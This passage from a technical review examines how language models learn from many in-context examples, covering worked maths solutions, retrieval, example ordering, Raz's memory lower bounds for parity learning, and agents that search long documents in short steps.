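The long-window versions of two published model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, also scored below their short-window versions on tests with few or no examples. These versions differ in more than window length, so this comparison is less conclusive than the controlled one. If the effect is real, a short isolated step might work better with a model trained for short inputs. But in the study by Bertsch and colleagues, the 80,000-token version of Llama 2 did about as well as the original on short prompts.

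Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the detailed work on blocks relied on Llama 2, released in 2023. The early plateau of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Clinic-150 suggests that today's strongest models may need far fewer examples for a task like Banking-77. They may also combine the examples in ways that small models can't.

Nearly all the tasks were also classification, where the answer is one of a fixed set of labels and a few similar examples are often enough to determine it. Bertsch and colleagues included one other task, summarising the conversations in SAMSum. More examples improved the results up to at least 250, but retrieved examples sometimes did worse than random ones. Xiao and colleagues point out that retrieval cannot work for estimating what percentage of a set of product reviews is positive. The model has to take every review into account, and retrieving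 only the most relevant few would leave out most of the evidence.

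## Learning to solve problems from worked solutions

The most similar labelled message is usually a good guide to the right label for a bank customer's message, but similarity is a less reliable guide in geometry. Two problems about right-angled triangles can share most of their words and still need different methods, so a search for similar problems may return solutions that don't help. If a model still gets better at geometry when its prompt includes more worked solutions (examples that show the reasoning steps as well as the answer), it may be learning something that it could not get from a single similar problem.

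### Which tasks depend on similar examples

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested this by taking examples away. For each question, they used BM25 to rank the examples in the prompt by similarity. They then ran the task once without the 10% most similar examples and once without the 10% least similar. At each prompt length, they divided the two scores:

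ratio = score without the least similar 10% ÷ score without the most similar 10%

The average over seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, is the sample learning ratio. Here is the calculation for an imaginary task, with invented scores and only three lengths:

| Prompt length in tokens | Without the least similar 10% | Without the most similar 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 1.25 |
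| 8,000 | 60 | 50 | 1.20 |
| 64,000 | 69 | 60 | 1.15 |

The average ratio is 1.20, so losing similar examples hurts performance on this task more than losing dissimilar ones. The ratio would be 1 if it made no difference which examples were missing.

Across six models, the ratio was high for classification tasks such as Banking-77 and Clinic-150, and for one reasoning task that closely resembles classification, in which the model reads a line of drawing code and picks which of ten shapes the code draws. The ratio was close to 1 for maths problems, summarising news, closing brackets in the right order, identifying the kind of error in a translation, and graduate-level science questions with explanations.

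Removing the most similar examples might also remove every example of the right label, so the researchers replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Scores on classification tasks then fell less, but these tasks still had the highest ratios. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, two large models did almost as well with only the most similar tenth of the examples as with all of them, which fits the lookup explanation for classification.

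### What a ratio near 1 can mean

Zou and colleagues call tasks with a ratio near 1 "all-sample learning" tasks and say they require the model to learn from all the examples. The ratio alone does not show this, because it would also be near 1 if any handful of examples were enough, or if the model learned nothing from the examples. Because BM25 compares words, a problem with the right method but different wording could also end up in either group.

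On ARC, a set of school science questions, each model scored about the same at every prompt length. To find other tasks where more examples don't help, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts of equal length, filled either with new examples or with repeated copies of the ones in the 1,000-token prompt. The copies did as well as new examples on ARC and on sorting words alphabetically, but new examples did better on the maths problems and on summarising. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, new examples did better than copies only when the examples explained the answers.

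The researchers kept nine tasks on which new examples beat copies. This table compares average scores on those nine with scores on the five tasks that depend on similar examples:

| Tasks | Model | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples matter | Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8 | 66.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Similar examples matter | Qwen2 72B | 36.4 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
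| Similar examples matter | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| New examples beat copies | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.5 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 13.9 |
| New examples beat copies | Qwen2 72B | 47.4 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| New examples beat copies | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 63.6 |

Longer prompts raised scores by about 40 points on the first group of tasks but only by 3 to 7 on the second. Most of the smaller gain came within the first 8,000 tokens, enough for about 20 to 40 worked maths solutions. The Llama models, however, kept improving at maths up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's performance collapsed. When asked how many pizzas with two different toppings can be made from nine toppings, it gave the correct answer, 36, with a 16,000-token prompt but answered 84 with the 128,000-token prompt.

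Upasani and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B stopped improving after even fewer examples. On the hardest part of GPQA, its accuracy rose with up to four worked solutions, then levelled off and declined. A few examples also gave nearly all of the benefit on ARC and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

### Rules that no single example shows

Some rules can't be worked out from one example. Three points on a curve aren't enough to tell whether it is part of a circle or a parabola, but 300 points can show this and also reveal that the curve is cut off at some height. Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) built *MIR-Bench* on this idea. They took short programs from coding exercises, ran them on thousands of inputs, and showed models between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs. The model then had to give the output for a new input without seeing the program.

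The researchers also compared adding new examples with repeating the same 16, using 300 programs on which they expected many examples to help most. Most of the five models did better with new examples. The advantage grew as they added examples, then shrank beyond 512. This is good evidence that models can combine information from many examples, although the gains were small even on these programs. Going from 16 to 256 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.8% to 56.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 49.8% to 55.0%. They did not test whether a few examples chosen for each input would have done as well.

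The models were usually less accurate when made to reason in writing before answering, and the gap widened with more examples. In another test, the model wrote a program that fitted the examples, and a computer ran it on the new input. With 256 examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60.5% this way and 62.2% when it answered directly. Compared with answering directly, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 6.7 points and Mistral Large 2 gained 7.8. For some models, then, a short program could replace hundreds of examples with little loss of accuracy.

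### Up to 128 worked solutions

Chung and colleagues made the most detailed study of long prompts of worked solutions, using maths problems from school competitions and questions about detective stories. They included at most 128 worked solutions in a prompt because a geometry solution can be 30 times as long as a Banking-77 example. Four of their models answer directly, while four others, including Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1, first write out long reasoning, which the researchers call thinking.

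The reasoning models generally improved at maths as the number of worked solutions grew, while the others were unstable and often got worse. Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy, so a larger model was not enough to prevent this. The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with a new set of examples, averaging over five random orders. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Worked solutions | Qwen3-14B, number theory | Qwen3-8B, number theory | Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Llama 3.1 8B, geometry |
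|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.3 | 83.5 | 58.4 | 23.6 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 85.2 | 59.0 | 22.2 |
| 64 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 57.7 | 26.0 |
| 128 (90 for the last two models) | 91.2 | 86.9 | 57.4 | 32.8 |

Of the four models, only the two Qwen3 models reason before answering. Qwen3-14B's steady rise in accuracy is the clearest sign of learning from a long prompt. But Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason first, also improved, although its accuracy varied a lot with the order of the examples. The difference between the two kinds of model is therefore less sharp than the first experiment suggested.

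The study's most striking result is for Qwen3-14B on geometry, where accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 worked solutions to 73.1% with 128, and the model's thinking became 24% shorter. But accuracy was 65.8% with 32 solutions and 65.1% with 64, so the whole gain came from the last doubling. On the detective stories, the same model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 72.7%.

GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, showed the opposite pattern. Its geometry score barely changed (76.0% with 16 solutions and 75.8% with 128), but its score on the detective stories rose from 80.5% to 85.7%. The percentages imply that there were only 154 detective questions, so this gain is eight more correct answers.

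To test whether thinking explains the improvement, the researchers switched it off in the Qwen3 models with 128 solutions in the prompt. Qwen3-14B lost 7.3 points on geometry and 3.2 on number theory. But thinking helps with maths problems anyway, and the researchers did not report how much accuracy the models lost without it when the prompt was short, so the result doesn't show that thinking helped the models learn from the examples.

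### How much the solutions themselves teach

A prompt full of worked solutions contains problems, answers and methods, and the gain could come from any of these. Chung and colleagues tested the methods by replacing every solution in the prompt with the solution to the first problem. Each problem kept its own correct answer, but the reasoning in between now belonged to a different problem. These are the geometry scores:

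| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Replaced | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Replaced | 67.0 | 70.6 |

The lower scores at 128 examples are only weak evidence that the models learn methods from the solutions, although the researchers treat them as direct evidence. With useless solutions, Qwen3-8B still gained 8.1 of the 9.4 points it gained with correct ones, and Qwen3-14B gained about half as much as with correct ones. The test probably had 479 problems, so the differences at 128 examples are only 6 problems for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Qwen3-14B. Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement must have come from something else, such as the problems and their answers. This fits DeepMind's earlier finding that prompts containing only problems can also help.

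The researchers also replaced the textbook solutions with ones the model had written itself. With these, Qwen3-14B's average on number theory rose from 89.3% with 16 examples to 94.4% with 128, in each case about 3 points higher than with the same number of textbook solutions. With 32 of its own solutions, it scored 92.2%, more than with 128 textbook solutions.

Even solutions with wrong answers could help. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% on geometry with 16 of its own wrong solutions, compared with 23.6% with 16 correct ones from the textbook. Adding more wrong solutions hardly changed its score. The researchers conclude that a model learns best from reasoning it can easily follow. But a stronger model's solutions sometimes worked better than the model's own. On number theory, Qwen3-8B did better with Qwen3-14B's solutions when the prompt had 16 or 32 examples, and worse when it had 64 or 128.

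A model's own solutions are unlikely to contain many methods it couldn't already use. When they raise its accuracy, the gain probably comes from recalling a suitable approach or seeing how to set out its work, rather than from learning new mathematics. A long prompt may still be the best way to get this gain, since Qwen3-14B kept improving with up to 128 of its own solutions. Learning the vocabulary of Oro or Kalamang is different because the model cannot supply that information itself.

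### When similar problems mislead

Chung and colleagues tested retrieval with a model that turns each problem into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They ranked the training problems by how closely their vectors matched the test problem's, then filled one prompt with the most similar problems and another with the least similar. Similar examples had worked better on Banking-77, but on geometry, number theory and the detective stories they did worse than either the dissimilar examples or the original, unsorted set. This held for both kinds of model.

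One test problem gives a right-angled triangle with short sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees and divides it into two pieces, and the task is to find the length of the longer piece. The longest side is 100, and the smaller triangle containing the longer piece has the same shape as the whole triangle. The ratio of the piece to 80 is therefore the same as the ratio of 80 to 100, so the piece is 64 long.

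The search returned a problem that, like the test problem, had a diagram of several right-angled triangles and asked for a length. Every triangle in the retrieved problem had a 60-degree angle, so the solution halved 24 to get 12, then halved 12 to get 6. Halving does not work for the test problem, so a model that imitates this solution will get the wrong answer.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, found the same danger with much shorter prompts. They gave five reasoning models one to three solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 to problems similar to the test problem. On AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA the losses were smaller, at 4% to 8% with three solutions. In one case, a model had to find numbers made of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The worked solution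 it was given used the same digits for a different purpose and split them into two groups that each add up to 18, and the model copied that step.

These losses may not conflict with the gains that Chung and colleagues report for reasoning models, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared a few similar examples with none, while Chung and colleagues mainly compared 16 ordinary examples with 128. The solutions also differed, because DeepSeek-R1 writes long reasoning with false starts and corrections. Both results are consistent with the view that a few examples chosen for similar wording can mislead a model, and that a larger and more varied set does less harm.

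Wang and colleagues then found a way to make the similar examples useful. The model first notes how the example problem differs from the new one. It then reads the example's solution and writes down which techniques apply to the new problem. Finally, it solves the new problem using those notes but not the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 34% without examples to 48%, a gain of about four of the competition's 30 problems.

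Part of the improvement probably comes from giving the model more attempts at each problem. The researchers also tested three smaller models with a simpler method that takes a similar amount of work, in which the model solves each problem three times and gives its most common answer. Using the notes scored only 1 to 3 points higher than this method on AIME. Still, the experiment shows that the call that solves the problem does not need the example in its prompt, and that leaving it out may even help.

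### The order of the examples

In classification, the order of the examples matters less as the prompt grows. Chung and colleagues report the opposite for worked solutions. When they put the same examples in five random orders, accuracy varied more between orders with more examples. They repeated this with new examples, and the spread again grew for three models but not for Qwen3-14B, where it was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128. Five orders are too few to measure such differences precisely.

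Their explanation is that a model learns better when each example leads smoothly to the next, as in a good textbook. They measure smoothness by turning each example, including its solution, into a vector. The sequence of examples then traces a path through a space with many dimensions. If e₁ to eₙ are the vectors and vᵢ = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁ is the step from one example to the next, the path turns at example i by the angle

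θᵢ = arccos( vᵢ · vᵢ₊₁ / (|vᵢ| |vᵢ₊₁|) )

The sum of these angles is the path's total curvature. If three examples lie on a straight line at positions 1, 2 and 3, visiting them in that order gives a curvature of 0. Going from 1 to 3 and then back to 2 reverses direction, which adds 180 degrees. Across random orders of maths examples, curvature and accuracy had a correlation of −0.55, so orders with lower curvature tended to give higher accuracy.

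There are far too many possible orders to check them all. The researchers' method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, therefore treats the task like planning a short route through many cities. It gives each pair of examples a cost, which is the distance between them plus an estimate of how sharply the path would turn there. It builds a route by repeatedly moving to the cheapest next example, improves the route by reversing parts of it, and cuts the resulting loop at its longest link. This takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. These are the geometry scores:

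| Examples | GPT-5.2, original order | GPT-5.2, smooth order | Qwen3-14B, original order | Qwen3-14B, smooth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 76.0 | 81.2 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| 32 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| 64 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 65.1 | 68.9 |
| 128 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 73.1 | 73.9 |

The largest gain was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 with 64 examples. Computing the vectors with a different model reduced the gain at 64 examples to 1.5 points. On the detective stories, GPT-5.2 with 128 examples improved from 85.7% to 88.3% with either set of vectors.

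A smooth order also places related examples next to each other, which might be why it helps. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a second order that kept related examples close but made the path turn sharply. The smooth order scored higher in all 16 comparisons on number theory and geometry, by an average of 2.7 points. This is the best evidence that smoothness itself matters. But the average advantage fell from 4.1 points with 16 examples to 1.8 with 128, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that order matters more in longer prompts.

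GPT-5.2 got its best geometry score with only 16 examples in a smooth order. Sixteen worked maths solutions take about 3,000 to 6,500 tokens, so an isolated step could include all of them.

### Whether a chosen few would do

The experiments of Chung and colleagues rule out retrieval that matches problems by the meaning of their questions. A search could instead match them by method. For the triangle problem, a first call to the model might return the idea of looking for triangles of the same shape, and a search could then find solutions that use it. None of these studies tried this, and it would fail whenever the first call returned the wrong method.

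Examples can also be chosen by how much they help. In *From Few to Many*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro on three reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier models. The model wrote the worked solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. They then measured accuracy with many random subsets of these solutions in the prompt, and fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each example contributed.

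Most of the accuracy came from a small number of examples. In a task on identifying what a pronoun refers to, fewer than 20 of the best examples worked almost as well as all 42. In a task on naming shapes from drawing code, the best 10 worked at least as well as the worst 30. When the researchers added examples from best to worst in this task and a logical deduction task, accuracy peaked early and then fell. This suggests that a larger random set can help simply because it is more likely to include the few good examples.

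The same few examples served for every question, so they could go into every isolated step without a new search. Finding them in the first place requires many test runs on questions with known answers. Larger sets of examples became worthwhile again once the solutions were improved. When Wan and colleagues had the model rewrite all its solutions with the best five examples as a guide, the rewritten set did better than the original at every size.

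These results support long prompts of worked solutions less strongly than the failure of similarity search first suggests. The best evidence for long prompts is Qwen3-14B's improvement in number theory, which continued up to 128 examples, and GPT-5.2's gain of about the same size on the detective stories. Nobody has compared either result with that of a short prompt of examples chosen for their usefulness. A million-token window could also hold several thousand worked maths solutions, far more than 128. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with much stronger models, which may have little left to learn from school competition problems.

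## A proved limit on learning with little memory

The experiments so far cannot settle whether any task requires a model to see its examples together, because when a short prompt does worse than a long one, better-chosen examples or a stronger model might close the gap. For simple tasks with exact definitions, mathematicians can prove how much information any learner must remember from one example to the next.

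Averaging a long list of ratings is easy with little memory, because each step needs only the sum and the count so far. If the ratings are 4, 5 and 3, the first step passes on (4, 1), the second (9, 2) and the third (12, 3), which gives an average of 4. The last pair determines the average as well as the full list does. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. The share of positive product reviews, which retrieval cannot estimate, can be computed the same way. Two running counts are enough for a million reviews, and they take up about 40 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1).

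### Learning a hidden parity

In parity learning, the learner has to find a secret string of zeros and ones from labeled examples. Each example is a random string of the same length. Its label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in the positions where the secret has a one, and 0 otherwise.

If the secret is 101, positions 1 and 3 count. The string 110 has a single one in those positions, so its label is 1. The string 011 also has a single one there and gets the label 1, while 111 has two and gets 0. This table shows the labels that each possible secret would give:

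| Possible secret | Label of 110 | Label of 011 | Label of 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 101 gives the labels 1, 1 and 0. The first two examples leave two candidates, 010 and 101, which differ in every position. So a learner that has seen only those two examples doesn't know the value of any position in the secret, even though it has ruled out six of the eight candidates.

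With all three examples, the learner can add strings position by position, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Adding 111 and 011 gives 100, and their labels add to 1, so the secret includes position 1. Adding 111 and 110 gives 001 with the label 1, so it includes position 3. Adding 110 and 100 gives 010 with the label 0, so it doesn't include position 2. This procedure is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve a set of linear equations. For a secret with n positions, it almost always succeeds with a few more than n random examples.

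Copying the label of the most similar example, which works well for bank customers' messages, would do no better here than tossing a coin. For example, 110 and 011 each differ from 111 in only one position, yet both have the opposite label. In general, any two different strings, however alike, get the same label from exactly half of all possible secrets (leaving aside the string of all zeros, whose label is always 0).

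Keeping a running count of the ones in each position doesn't help either. With the secret 101, four strings have the label 1: 100, 110, 001 and 011. Each position contains a one in exactly two of them, so a learner can't tell from the counts which positions matter.

### Raz's theorem

Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager (2015), in *Memory, Communication, and Statistical Queries*, asked whether a learner can efficiently learn a rule with only as much memory as it takes to write the rule down. They conjectured that it can't learn parity this way, and Raz (2016) proved this in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*. To learn a parity rule over n bits from a stream of random examples read one at a time, a learner needs either memory of order n² bits or a number of examples that grows exponentially with n.

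In exact terms, for every constant c below 1/20 there is a constant α above 0 with the following property. A learner with at most cn² bits of memory that reads at most 2^(αn) examples finds the secret with a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−αn). The abstract uses c = 1/25, which gives a limit of n²/25 bits. For n = 1,000, that is 40,000 bits. Three known methods show what a learner can do with different amounts of memory:

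| Method, for n = 1,000 | Memory in bits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Store the examples, then solve them | About 1,000,000 | Just over 1,000 |
| Solve them as they arrive | About 250,000 | About 2,000 |
| Test one possible secret at a time | Just over 1,000 | Up to about 10³⁰¹ |

The second method saves memory by keeping its equations simplified. After k useful examples, it has k equations, each solved for a different position, so it only needs to store how each one depends on the other n − k positions. That takes k(n − k) bits, which peaks at n²/4 when k = n/2, or 250,000 bits for n = 1,000. Raz's theorem covers memories below 50,000 bits, so it leaves the range from 50,000 to 250,000 bits unresolved.

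With 40,000 bits of memory, the guarantee is weaker than the word "exponential" suggests. Raz's proof requires α to be less than (5/3)(1/20 − c), or 1/60 when c is 1/25. With n = 1,000, the guarantee covers about 65,000 examples and limits the chance of success to less than 1 in 10,000. With 20,000 bits, it covers more than 500 trillion examples. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) pairs n²/25 bits with 2^(n/25) examples, but Raz's proof does not establish that number of examples.

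### Why a small memory fails

Raz begins with a learner whose memory is a list of equations about the secret, each an example or a sum of examples. The learner may drop equations to save space. For n = 1,000, it must at some point hold 200 independent equations, a fifth of the total, to find the secret.

The 200 equations in a particular memory state have sums that form 2²⁰⁰ strings. A new example brings the learner closer to this state only if the example, alone or added to equations already in memory, gives one of those strings. The learner's memory provides at most 2²⁰⁰ sums, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible examples, so the chance of progress is at most 2²⁰⁰ × 2²⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The learner must make progress 200 times to reach the state, and the limit on the chance falls with every success, down to 2⁻⁷⁹⁹ for the last step.

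Any one such state is therefore extremely unlikely to be reached, but the learner only has to reach one of many. A learner with a large memory succeeds because it has so many possible states that it is almost certain to reach a useful one, while a learner with a small memory has too few for that.

The hard part of the proof concerns learners that use their memory in some other way. Raz showed that a learner with a list of equations can imitate any other learner almost exactly, but needs many more states to do so. Here is the resulting calculation for n = 1,000, with 40,000 bits of memory and 65,536 examples. Each factor is a power of two, so multiplying the factors means adding the exponents:

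| Factor | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Chance of progress at 200 given moments | −139,900 |
| Ways to choose those moments | 3,200 |
| Possible contents of the memory | 40,000 |
| States needed to imitate each of them | 96,450 |
| Number of time steps and smaller factors | 28 |
| Total | −222 |

The chance of ever having 200 equations is at most 2⁻²²², which is negligible. Most of the final limit of 1 in 10,000 comes from small errors in the imitation. With 50,000 bits of memory, the total would be positive, so the argument would prove nothing.

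### How many tokens of notes that is

When each step reads one new example and the notes from the step before, the notes serve as the learner's memory. In a model with a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens (2¹⁷), each token can hold at most 17 bits, so 40,000 bits need at least 2,353 tokens, and notes that dense would look like gibberish. Groups of three digits hold about 10 bits each, so notes written that way would need about 4,000 tokens if the model reads each group as one token. Ordinary English is predictable and holds perhaps 4 bits per token, so it would need about 10,000 tokens. These are rough estimates, but a page of notes is clearly too short.

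The theorem also applies to steps that read several examples at once, as long as the notes and examples together stay below the memory limit, because a learner that reads one example at a time could store the whole group. For instance, it covers steps that read 20 examples each and pass on up to 1,100 tokens of notes. It would also apply to a more capable model, since Raz allows the learner any fixed program and unlimited computation.

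By contrast, just over 1,000 examples written as zeros and ones, at three digits per token, take about 340,000 tokens and fit in a million-token window. Memory is then no longer an obstacle, though a model might still fail to solve the equations in one call.

Isolated steps that report separately face a related problem. Steinhardt and colleagues proved strong limits on learning parity when the learner extracts only a few bits from each example. A short report on one string and its label leaves out most of the equation, and the step that writes it has no information about which part the other steps will need.

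### Reading the examples more than once

In Raz's setting, the learner cannot reread an example it has not stored. The theorem therefore does not cover learners that can return to examples kept in a file, as some agents can. How much rereading helps depends on how often the learner does it.

Garg, Raz and Tal (2019), in *Time-Space Lower Bounds for Two-Pass Learning*, proved the first such limit for a learner that reads the same stream twice in the same order. The learner needs either memory of order n^1.5 bits or a number of examples that grows like 2^√n. The second reading is harder to analyse because the learner may already remember something about the examples still to come, and those examples could then reveal much more about the secret.

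*Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) raised the limit back to order n² bits for any fixed number of readings. The result describes what happens as n grows. It is weak at realistic sizes because its general formula divides n² by a constant times 10¹⁸ for two readings and by a constant times 10⁵⁴ for three.

They also found a method that saves memory by rereading. It divides the equations into blocks, stores only a few blocks at a time and recomputes the others from the stream. With q readings, it needs memory of order n²/log q, so halving the memory requires squaring the number of readings.

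A learner that can read the examples thousands of times doesn't need a large memory. *Near-Quadratic Time Multivariate Polynomial Interpolation* (2026) describes Wiedemann's method, which solves a set of equations by repeatedly multiplying it by a string. For each multiplication, the learner goes through the stored examples and notes whether each shares an odd or even number of ones with the current string. These notes form the next string. The learner needs only one bit from each string to work out a formula that combines the strings into the secret.

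According to *Resolution of Linear Algebra for the Discrete Logarithm Problem* (2014), the method takes about 3n multiplications and leaves the equations unchanged. For n = 1,000, that means about 3,000 readings of the file, or several times that if the learner has to restart after an unlucky choice of bits. The learner stores only a handful of 1,000-bit strings, far below Raz's limit. Each string takes about 100 tokens if the model writes it as a decimal number in groups of three digits. A model working in short steps could therefore learn a parity that it couldn't learn from a single reading with short notes, as long as it made no mistakes in a very long computation.

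### Rules with a short summary

The theorem also does not apply to the many rules that a learner can find from a short running summary, such as an average. *A General Memory-Bounded Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a framework called statistical queries, in which the learner sees only approximate averages over the examples. The learner might ask, for instance, how often messages containing the word "stolen" have a certain label. Each question can be answered by keeping a running count, so a learner with little memory can work through the questions one at a time if it has enough examples.

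A rule that is short to write down may still need a large memory to learn. The parity secret, for example, has only n bits. *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, by Kol, Raz and Tal, showed that parity remains hard even if the secret picks only slightly more than log n / log log n positions. The learner then needs either memory that grows faster than n or a number of examples that grows faster than any fixed power of n. The same holds for small decision trees, in which the answer to each yes-or-no question determines the next question. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) found that wrong labels make parity harder still. If each label is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the memory limit rises to order n²/ε.

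Brown, Bun and Smith (2022) point out in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* that these results do not obviously extend to the kinds of rules that machine learning usually deals with. In one of the simpler rules they studied, the examples fall into k groups, and in each group one of d yes-or-no features determines the label. With 77 groups and 1,000 features, the whole rule fits in about 770 bits. But a learner that sees close to the minimum number of examples needs memory of order dk, or roughly 77,000 bits, ignoring constants and logarithms.

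This limit is much less strict than the one for parity, because the memory a learner needs falls in proportion as the number of examples rises: ten times as many examples reduce it to about a tenth. The learner can test a few features, discard the ones that fail and move on to the next few. This does not work for parity, because a single position shows no connection with the label until the learner has accounted for all the others. *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extends these results to repeated readings and shows that reading N examples L times is no better than reading L × N new ones.

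All these limits apply to finding a rule, not to using it. A 1,000-bit parity secret can be written in about 100 tokens. One process with enough memory could find the secret and pass it to every isolated step, and each step could then label a new string without seeing any examples.

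## Reading a long input in short pieces

The limit on learners with little memory does not apply when the learner can reread examples stored in a file. Belcak and colleagues tested this approach by storing long documents as files, having Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search them using only short calls, and comparing the scores with those from runs where call length was unrestricted.

### Searching instead of reading through

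The models worked as agents, which means that each ran in a loop where it wrote a command, a program ran the command, and the result was added to the conversation. Each agent started with the question and the names and sizes of the files, but none of their text.

The model reads the file mainly with two commands. `grep` lists every line that matches a pattern, with its line number, and `doc-read` prints a passage of up to 8,000 characters. `grep` searches the whole file, but only the matching lines enter the model's context.

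In the strictest runs on long documents, each conversation was limited to 16,000 tokens. At 12,000, the program prompted the model to stop and write a note for the next conversation, which began with only the original question and that note. The model's instructions were to record the best answer so far, the evidence with exact values and locations, the failed attempts and the remaining steps, and to separate verified facts from assumptions. Ordinary summaries worked less well because they tend to give every event equal weight, while a good note includes only what the next conversation will need.

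### Thirty-six lines of a Kalamang grammar

In one recorded run, on a Kalamang question from LongBench v2, the agent had to translate a sentence using a grammar of about a million characters, or 19,000 lines. It searched the file for a word from the sentence and got back a line number. It then printed 36 lines at that point to see the explanation and examples around the match.

For the sentence about the dog that bit the fish, the same two steps might look like this (the file name and line numbers are invented):

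```
grep -n -i 'koraru' grammar.txt           finds the verb on line 8137
doc-read grammar.txt --lines 8120:8155    prints the 36 lines around it
```

Thirty-six lines are about 0.2% of the book, or roughly 1,900 characters. They are likely to include the most useful kind of material, because a search for a Kalamang word tends to find the book's example sentences, and Aycock and colleagues found that models learn mostly from those. An agent that expects word forms to change can search for the pattern "ki[pw]", which finds both "kip" (snake) and "kiwan" (my snake). It can also try again when a search finds nothing, unlike a retrieval program that runs only once, before the model sees the question.

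The run is an illustration, so it can't show how often this works. The question was also multiple-choice. An agent may need only one or two words to rule out the three wrong translations, whereas the original Kalamang test requires it to write the whole sentence.

### Scores with a 16,000-token limit

The table gives results for four of the seven long-input tests. LongBench v2 and AA-LCR scores are percentages of correct answers, LOONG scores are averages out of 100, and RULER scores are the percentage of required items that the model found.

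| Test | Opus 4.5, no limit | Opus 4.5, 16K limit | GPT-5.6 Sol, no limit | GPT-5.6 Sol, 16K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

On LongBench v2, the models seem to have searched the files even in the runs without a limit, which Belcak and colleagues describe as full-input runs. Opus took in about 35,000 new tokens per question and GPT-5.6 Sol about 18,000, although half of the texts are longer than 54,000 words. Both models also reused large numbers of stored tokens, as an agent does when it resends its growing conversation with each command, whereas they reused none in the other three tests. The limit hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote an average of 0.1 notes per question. The LongBench v2 scores show that dropping the history does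 little harm, but they provide almost no evidence about what a model misses by not reading the whole text.

AA-LCR is a better test. It has 100 questions about sets of real documents, such as company reports and legal texts, and each set averages about 100,000 tokens. Without a limit, the models read about that much for each question. With the limit, GPT-5.6 Sol read only about 11,000 new tokens and got one more question right, while Opus got 19 more right. At list prices, the cost fell by about half for Opus and by more than two thirds for GPT-5.6 Sol.

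However, the agents also wrote much more. On AA-LCR they produced about 3,000 tokens per question, compared with fewer than 500 in the full-input runs. On LOONG, which asks 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases and papers, they produced 4,000 to 9,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 200. Some of the gain may come from reasoning at greater length. To separate this effect from that of reading in pieces, the researchers would have had to let the models write just as much in the full-input runs.

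The large gains on RULER, a set of artificial tests such as finding hidden numbers, are less informative. The texts were about 256,000 or 500,000 tokens long, but Opus 4.5 has a 200,000-token window, so its full-input run can't have included the whole text. Many of the test items are also well suited to keyword search.

On AA-LCR, the agents answered most questions before their first conversation filled up, so they wrote no notes for those questions. On LongBench v2 and LOONG, Opus's conversations stayed about the same length however long the documents were. Both observations suggest that the typical question depends on a few passages. When it does, searching for those passages replaces reading the long context, and the notes hardly matter.

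### Where the short limit costs accuracy

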